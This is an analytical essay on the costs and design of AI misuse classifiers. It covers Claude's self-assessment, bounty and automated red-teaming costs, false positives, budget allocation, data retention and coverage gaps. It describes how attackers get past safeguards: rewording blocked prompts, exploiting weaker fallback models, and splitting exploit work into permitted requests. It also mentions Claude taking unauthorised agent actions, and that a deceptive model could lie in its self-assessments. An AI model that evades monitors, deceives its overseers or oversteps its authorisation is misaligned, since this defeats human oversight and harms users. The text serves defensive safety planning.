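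When Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, the attack success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to attackers being able to see which messages the system blocked and keep rewording them. Some of the attacks may also have misled Claude. Either way, this is a strong reason not to replace real-time classifiers with self-assessment.

Anthropic therefore runs it silently. The first harmful answer still reaches the user, but the attacker doesn't learn that Claude has flagged it. Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to the safety team. Grouping makes a 1% false-positive rate more manageable. If false flags were independent, an honest user with 20 conversations a day would have an 18% chance of at least one, but only about a 0.1% chance of three or more. Someone using Claude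 for fraud in all 20 conversations would almost certainly get at least three flags.

However, false flags tend to be correlated. A security researcher may have 20 similar conversations that all look like preparations for an attack. Anthropic can note in the assessment instruction that an organisation has permission to test a particular system. Claude then clears work on that system and continues to flag attacks on others. The note gives the classifier information about the user that a larger model could not supply.

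Self-assessment is also poorly suited to catching a model that misbehaves on purpose, because a future model that deceived users in its replies could lie in its assessments too. It has, however, recorded cases in which Claude, while acting as an agent, took actions the user had not authorised.

### Using a large model to find real examples

A large model can also supply realistic data for smaller classifiers. When self-assessment has a 78% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, a flagged conversation is about 78 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a person would need to read about 1,300 flagged conversations to find one, instead of 100,000 random ones. Reading the conversations with the highest priority scores first should reduce that number further.

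Email and moderation teams used their existing classifiers in a similar way, but those could easily miss harm unlike anything in their training data. A general model is more likely to detect it. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. In one investigation, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams.

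These are real attacks from the service that the classifiers protect, which synthetic data can only imitate. A developer could have people check the flagged conversations and then train a small real-time classifier on them. The gain would come from realistic data, but a large model would have made it practical to collect. Anthropic has not published how much its other classifiers improved, or whether the improvement came from retraining on these conversations or from changing the rules. A hundred thousand violations from one customer may also be very similar, so they could add much less variety than the same number from many customers.

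Self-assessment may also be weakest where much of the misuse happens. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its outputs), involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Because each model assesses its own conversations, an attacker who chooses a smaller model also gets a less capable classifier. Anthropic could have a larger model review those conversations, but it would have to process them from the beginning, which would remove most of the saving from self-assessment.

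## What improvements cost and how to divide a safeguard budget

AI companies publish much less about what their classifiers cost than about how many attacks the classifiers catch. The best public cost figures are for attacking a classifier. Rough arithmetic gives estimates for some other costs, and it suggests that running a classifier on all traffic for a year can cost thousands of times as much as training it once.

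### What attacks, labels and training cost

Anthropic's first bounty programme paid out about $95,000, or about $20 an hour for the 4,720 hours that Sharma and colleagues estimate participants spent on it. The 90% confidence interval for the hours, 3,242 to 7,417, gives a range of $13 to $29 an hour. The rate is low partly because Anthropic paid for successful answers rather than time. A participant could earn up to $15,000 for one report, but the average for the 113 reports was about $800. The total excludes the time of Anthropic's staff.

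Automated attacks have since become a strong alternative to bounty programs. In 2026, Anthropic tried an automated system on its biological-weapons classifiers. It matched or beat the best human bounty entry in all 24 comparisons, and took at most two days instead of weeks to months.

Anthropic gave no price for this, but another of its automated attackers allows a rough estimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a model that tries to get help with cyberattacks from a guarded Claude. It can make 400 calls and return to an earlier point in the conversation when a classifier blocks it. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If each call used 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, 400 calls would cost $100. Running the attacking model might double that to $200 per attempt, about the cost of ten hours of bounty work.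 The system that beat the bounties may have made far more calls.

Public prices for expert labels are harder to find, but the price of a single label matters less than the number of labels a developer must buy to find one harmful example. Suppose an expert earns $60 an hour and takes two minutes per conversation, so each label costs $2. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, finding one by reading at random costs about $200,000. Halving the expert's wage would reduce that to about $100,000. Using Claude's self-assessment to choose which conversations to read would reduce it to about $2,600, because the expert would read only about 1,300.

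A training run is cheap by comparison. Training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a guard with 8 billion parameters needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations to train on a million examples of 1,000 tokens each. A rented AI chip that did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about 33 hours and cost about $100 at an assumed $3 an hour. Real projects cost far more because developers train many versions and pay engineers to compare them.

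Running the same guard takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The average Claude.ai exchange that Sharma and colleagues measured had about 19,900 tokens, so checking one would cost about 0.07 cents. At 10 million exchanges a day, that adds up to $2.4 million a year.

The guarded model's price gives another estimate of running costs. At Fable 5.1's list price, the same average exchange costs about 22 cents, or $814 million a year for 10 million exchanges a day. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of an answer, which would be $193 million a year here. The later system with a probe added about 1%, or $8 million. These are upper estimates, since list prices include a profit margin and Anthropic charges only $0.25 per million tokens for text the model has already processed. If all the input were charged at that rate, the two figures would be $30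 million and $1.3 million.

The three kinds of improvement therefore spread their costs differently over time:

| Improvement | Mostly paid once | Paid for as long as the classifier runs |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Finding and labelling examples, retraining | Replacing examples as attacks change |
| Larger model | Retraining | Extra computation on every message |
| New design | Engineers' time, testing | Maintenance, and more or less computation depending on the design |

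The developer also has to retrain a probe whenever the guarded model changes, but can usually reuse new data with the next model.

### What false positives cost

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted users get Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity. Comparing the two therefore shows how much Fable's stricter safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computational biology, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the true loss could be close to zero or as much as 10 points.

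paddo (2026) points out in a blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, that none of those fields is cybersecurity. The post quotes Anthropic's explanation that its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" had intervened on some of the tasks. If Anthropic ran the test before it updated those safeguards, users of the released version may lose less than 5 points.

How much harm a false positive does depends on what happens to the flagged request. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the previous version, Fable 5, fell back to Opus in 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials, yet was only slightly behind Mythos 5 on most coding tests. The fallback was evidently good enough for much of the work. On two other benchmarks, any task on which the safeguards intervened scored zero.

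But the fallback model can also be easier to attack. In one of the tests that paddo summarises, 64% of an automated attacker's requests went to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came from that model's responses, and none came from the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave. The classifier was right to flag many of the attacker's requests, so the problem is partly due to correct flags too. A developer who improves the classifier but keeps a weak fallback model may gain less than they would expect from the detection rate.

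False positives can also drive customers away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded an AI routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, though the article gives no sales figures. Anthropic had said in June that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly".

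In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends that choice by arguing that Anthropic would not have released Fable without the safeguards, so users would have been using Opus all of the time instead of being sent back to it 5% of the time. This is a good argument for releasing the model with an imprecise classifier, but a more precise one would have given users the same model with fewer interruptions from false positives.

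Anthropic announced that Fable 5.1 would have about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users and 85% fewer on medical or biology questions. Part of the reduction came from changing the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps people defend their own software, but it is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs. Rewriting a policy costs little, so a developer should check whether the rules are too broad before paying for a classifier that enforces them more accurately.

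### What delay costs

A classifier that isn't ready can delay a whole product. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. He said the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and that the company had accepted "costly delays" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

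The release pause is separate from Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists the two separately and notes that models already on sale are unaffected. Anthropic gave no end date for the release pause and no estimate of lost revenue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says only that the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

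The work also takes people away from other projects. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect a large loss, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

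Developers can release a product sooner by lowering the classifier's threshold and accepting more false positives. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that flagged too much, then improved the classifier over the following months. In November, it delayed release instead. Lowering the threshold only works if the classifier scores most attacks higher than most ordinary requests. If it gives a new kind of attack a very low score, a threshold low enough to catch that attack would also flag too many ordinary requests.

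### A procedure for dividing the money

The classifier is only one of several things a safeguard budget pays for. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five practices: filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing it before release. Vetting security professionals and giving them a less restricted model may prevent more false positives than any change to the classifier. For the money that does go to classifiers, a developer could proceed as follows:

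1. Collect the attacks that the classifier recently missed, and sort them by cause.
2. Run a small pilot of each plausible remedy: new data, a larger model or a new design. Change one thing at a time.
3. Test every pilot on the same held-out attacks, at the same false-positive rate.
4. Divide the reduction in misses by the full cost over the time the classifier will be in service.
5. Pay for the option that prevents the most misses per dollar, then repeat the pilots with the improved classifier.

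Sorting by cause can save the most money because it rules out some remedies before anyone pays for a pilot. A few quick checks help tell the causes apart.

| What the developer finds | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| An expert who reads only what the classifier read can't tell that it is harmful | Missing information | A design that reads more |
| Adding a few dozen similar examples lets the classifier catch others of the same kind | Unfamiliar attacks | New data |
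| A larger model with the same training catches them | Limited ability | A larger model |
| Experts disagree about the label | Unclear rules | A clearer policy |
| The classifier never received the text | A gap in coverage | Repairs to the system |

Outside testing of Fable 5.1 produced an example of missing information. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get working attacks on known software flaws, and could not get one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten of the 11 possible breaks it reported, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how it works, without showing Fable the target or the overall goal. Four of these ten eventually led to a working attack, with help from a weaker model. Training a classifier on more of these requests would teach it to block ordinary security work. A system that connected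 requests across conversations might do better, though the developer would still have to decide which combinations to forbid.

Each pilot can be small. A developer might label a tenth of the data it plans to buy, or train a larger model on the existing examples. The data should match the misuse that matters most. For Fable's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic started with harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and repeatedly added attacks from automated red teaming. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which Claude acts as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

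But the tests can't be too small. With 500 held-out attacks, a difference between miss rates of 12% and 13% could easily be due to chance. The harmless sample must be larger still. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless conversations produce only about ten flags, so the measured rate could easily be off by a third. With 100,000 conversations, the typical error is about a tenth of the rate. Results also vary by chance between training runs, as Howe and colleagues found, so a developer should train several versions of each pilot.

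For the fourth step, write N for the number of harmful conversations a year, m₀ and m₁ for the miss rates before and after the change, L for the years in service, C for the one-off cost and R for the yearly cost:

misses prevented per dollar = N · (m₀ − m₁) · L / (C + R · L)

Every pilot has the same false-positive rate, so false positives do not affect the ranking. If the aim is to reduce false positives, as it was for Fable 5.1, the developer can instead hold the detection rate constant and count the false positives each pilot prevents.

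### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, except for the larger model's running cost, which comes from the estimate above. A service has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful (36,500 a year). Its classifier misses 20% of the harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The developer runs three pilots and expects the new classifier to last a year.

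| Option | One-off cost | Yearly cost | New miss rate | Misses prevented in a year | Misses prevented per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data | $300,000 | $200,000 | 12% | 2,920 | 5.8 |
| Larger model | $50,000 | $2,400,000 | 14% | 2,190 | 0.9 |
| New design | $900,000 | $100,000 | 13% | 2,555 | 2.6 |

New data is the best purchase here. The larger model prevents three-quarters as many misses as new data does and costs about five times as much, and nearly all of that money goes to running the model.

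After paying for the data, the developer repeats the pilots. The easiest gains from data are now gone, and spending another $500,000 on data would reduce misses only from 12% to 11%, preventing 0.7 misses per $1,000. The new design would reduce them to 8%, preventing 1.5 per $1,000, so the developer spends the next part of the budget on the design. Dividing the whole budget according to the first table would have meant buying too much data.

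The ranking also depends on circumstances unrelated to how well each option detects attacks. The next table keeps the miss rates from the first set of pilots and changes one circumstance at a time.

| Circumstance | New data | Larger model | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| The classifier lasts three months | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The service has 500,000 conversations a day | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
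| A product is waiting, at $1 million a week | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The larger model is the better purchase in the last two rows. Running it on the smaller service costs $120,000 a year instead of $2.4 million, while finding and labelling data costs the same. With these figures, the larger model is the better purchase for any service with fewer than about 1.35 million conversations a day. A start-up with little traffic and no labelling team may therefore be right to use a large general model as its classifier, even if that would be the wrong choice for a company with a hundred times the traffic.

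The last row is based on assumed deployment times of one week for the larger model, six weeks for the data and ten weeks for the new design. The developer could release the product with the larger model and replace that model when the data is ready, which would avoid most of the larger model's running cost.

A cascade can make the larger model a better buy than new data even for the large service. If the existing classifier screened all the traffic and passed 5.5% of it to the larger model, as Anthropic's probe did in its live trial, running the larger model would cost $132,000 a year. It would then prevent 12 misses per $1,000 if it kept its full advantage, or 6 if the first stage missed enough attacks to halve that advantage. Both figures beat new data, leaving aside the cost of building the cascade. A developer should therefore work out how much of the traffic a larger model needs to read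 before rejecting it on price.

Counting all misses equally is a serious simplification, because a missed request for a spam email counts as much as a missed request for help with a nerve agent, and the spam is far more common. The developer can instead weight each type of miss by roughly how much harm it could do. For weapons, a better measure may be how long skilled attackers or an automated system need to find a universal jailbreak, because one such jailbreak can produce any number of harmful answers. The weights are a judgement, so the developer should check whether the ranking stays the same when they are ten times higher or lower.

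### Privacy limits on real traffic

The example assumes that the developer may read and keep users' conversations, which is often untrue. Many business customers pay for a promise that the AI company will store nothing. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the stated purposes, which include catching new attacks, finding abuse spread over several requests and reducing false positives. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* adds that Anthropic will use the data to manage malicious activity, not to train new models. Reducing false positives might involve training a classifier on the data, or only using the data to find and correct errors in the classifier's rules.

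A 30-day limit on keeping data matters most for small services. If 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a service with 10 million conversations a day has about 3,000 harmful ones on file at any time, while a service with 100,000 a day has about 30. The limit also makes it harder to test classifiers in time order, because a company that deletes older attacks can't check whether a new classifier still catches them. Forrester notes that Anthropic keeps some data for longer.

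By September, Anthropic was offering businesses a different arrangement, in which the data would be stored in cloud systems the customer controls. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes these safeguards as due to become available later in the year. Axios reports that Anthropic could still police malicious use. But storing data this way could make it harder for a company to collect training examples, and the data it can still use would come disproportionately from consumers. A classifier trained on that data might do worse on business traffic, where long technical tasks are more common.

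Protecting privacy can be easier when testing on real traffic than when training on it. To measure how often Fable 5.1's new safeguards blocked defensive work, Anthropic sampled conversations about finding software vulnerabilities, had a language model label them, and combined the results in a way that preserved users' privacy. A developer can also collect conversations from paid volunteers, much as Hotmail's feedback programme relied on unpaid ones, or have a model write new examples that share the structure of real attacks but none of the personal details. Rewritten examples lose some realism, so the developer should run a small pilot to check how much of the benefit remains.

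Data retention can be a safeguard expense. Storage costs little, but customers who won't accept retention may leave. In March 2026, Anthropic finished an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then began what it calls a major project to change its practices for certain future models.

### A reserve for new attacks

Spending the whole budget on the best pilots would leave nothing for an attack that appears the next month. Retraining on variants of a single example can work well, as *Rapid Response* showed, but only if staff are available to find the attack, check the new classifier and deploy it.

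The size of the reserve depends on how often new attacks arrive and how much each costs to fix. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company faces an average of six new kinds of jailbreak a year, arriving independently, and spends $25,000 on each. A reserve of $150,000 would cover an average year but fall short in about 39% of years. A reserve of $225,000, enough for nine, would be sufficient in about 92% of years. Attacks probably come in clusters, because people share successful methods, so a cautious company would keep more.

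Part of the reserve could pay for regular automated red teaming, which may find weaknesses early enough for the company to start repairs before anyone exploits them. At the end of the year, the company can spend what is left of the reserve on the next-best pilot.

### Coverage

Improving a classifier doesn't help with traffic it doesn't screen. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude to help train it. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there, or roughly 400,000 a day. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no flags.

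The contractors were not a low-risk group. Outside vendors had hired them, and Anthropic's report says many of those vendors could not have screened out even people seeking to make known weapons. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Anthropic's later search found no clearly concerning misuse. However, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

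The effect on detection is simple to calculate. With c for the share of harmful traffic that the classifier reads and d for its detection rate on that traffic:

overall detection rate = c · d

A classifier that scans 90% of harmful traffic and catches 95% of what it scans detects 85.5% of harmful traffic overall. Raising the catch rate to 97%, which might take a year's budget, would increase overall detection to 87.3%. Scanning the remaining 10% of harmful traffic, with the catch rate still at 95%, would increase it to 95%.

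The procedure above can't find this kind of failure, since a company can't sort misses it never recorded. A better check is to send known harmful test prompts through every route to the model, including those for staff, contractors and business partners, and confirm that each prompt produces a flag and a log entry. This check costs very little and should come before the pilots. The company should repeat it after every change to its systems, because the setting that caused Anthropic's gap was unrelated to the classifier.

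### Whether to prefer data by default

A lab has good reasons to skip most of this procedure and always spend on data first. Better examples don't make the classifier slower or more expensive to run, whereas a larger model adds a cost to every message. The examples can also be reused. Anthropic released new Claude models in September, October and November 2026, so a probe built for one of them may need retraining within months, but the same examples can train its replacement. The lab also needs realistic examples to test any other improvement it considers. Google's new probe design, for instance, looked hardly better than the old one until the researchers tested it on long prompts.

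However, a standing preference for data encourages developers to blame every miss on a shortage of examples. Training on single messages, however many, will not teach a classifier to catch an attack whose meaning depends on an earlier message. Anthropic's linear probe had stopped improving with more synthetic data, but a lab with a fixed quota for data would have kept buying it. Privacy also restricts realistic data more than the other options, and the data becomes less useful as attackers change their methods. If attacks change every few weeks, the developer should budget for realistic data as a recurring cost rather than a one-off purchase.

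The preference also suits large companies better than small ones. A large company has enough traffic to find real attacks in it and to make running a larger model expensive. A small developer doesn't, and may get more from renting a strong general model until its traffic grows.

On balance, it makes sense to buy realistic test data first, whatever the lab expects to need, since a mistake there would distort every later choice. For training data, it seems better to follow the pilot results and choose it by default only when they are too close to call. A lab that can't afford pilots could still sort fifty recent misses by cause in a day or two, which would often be enough to show that a data project was the wrong remedy.
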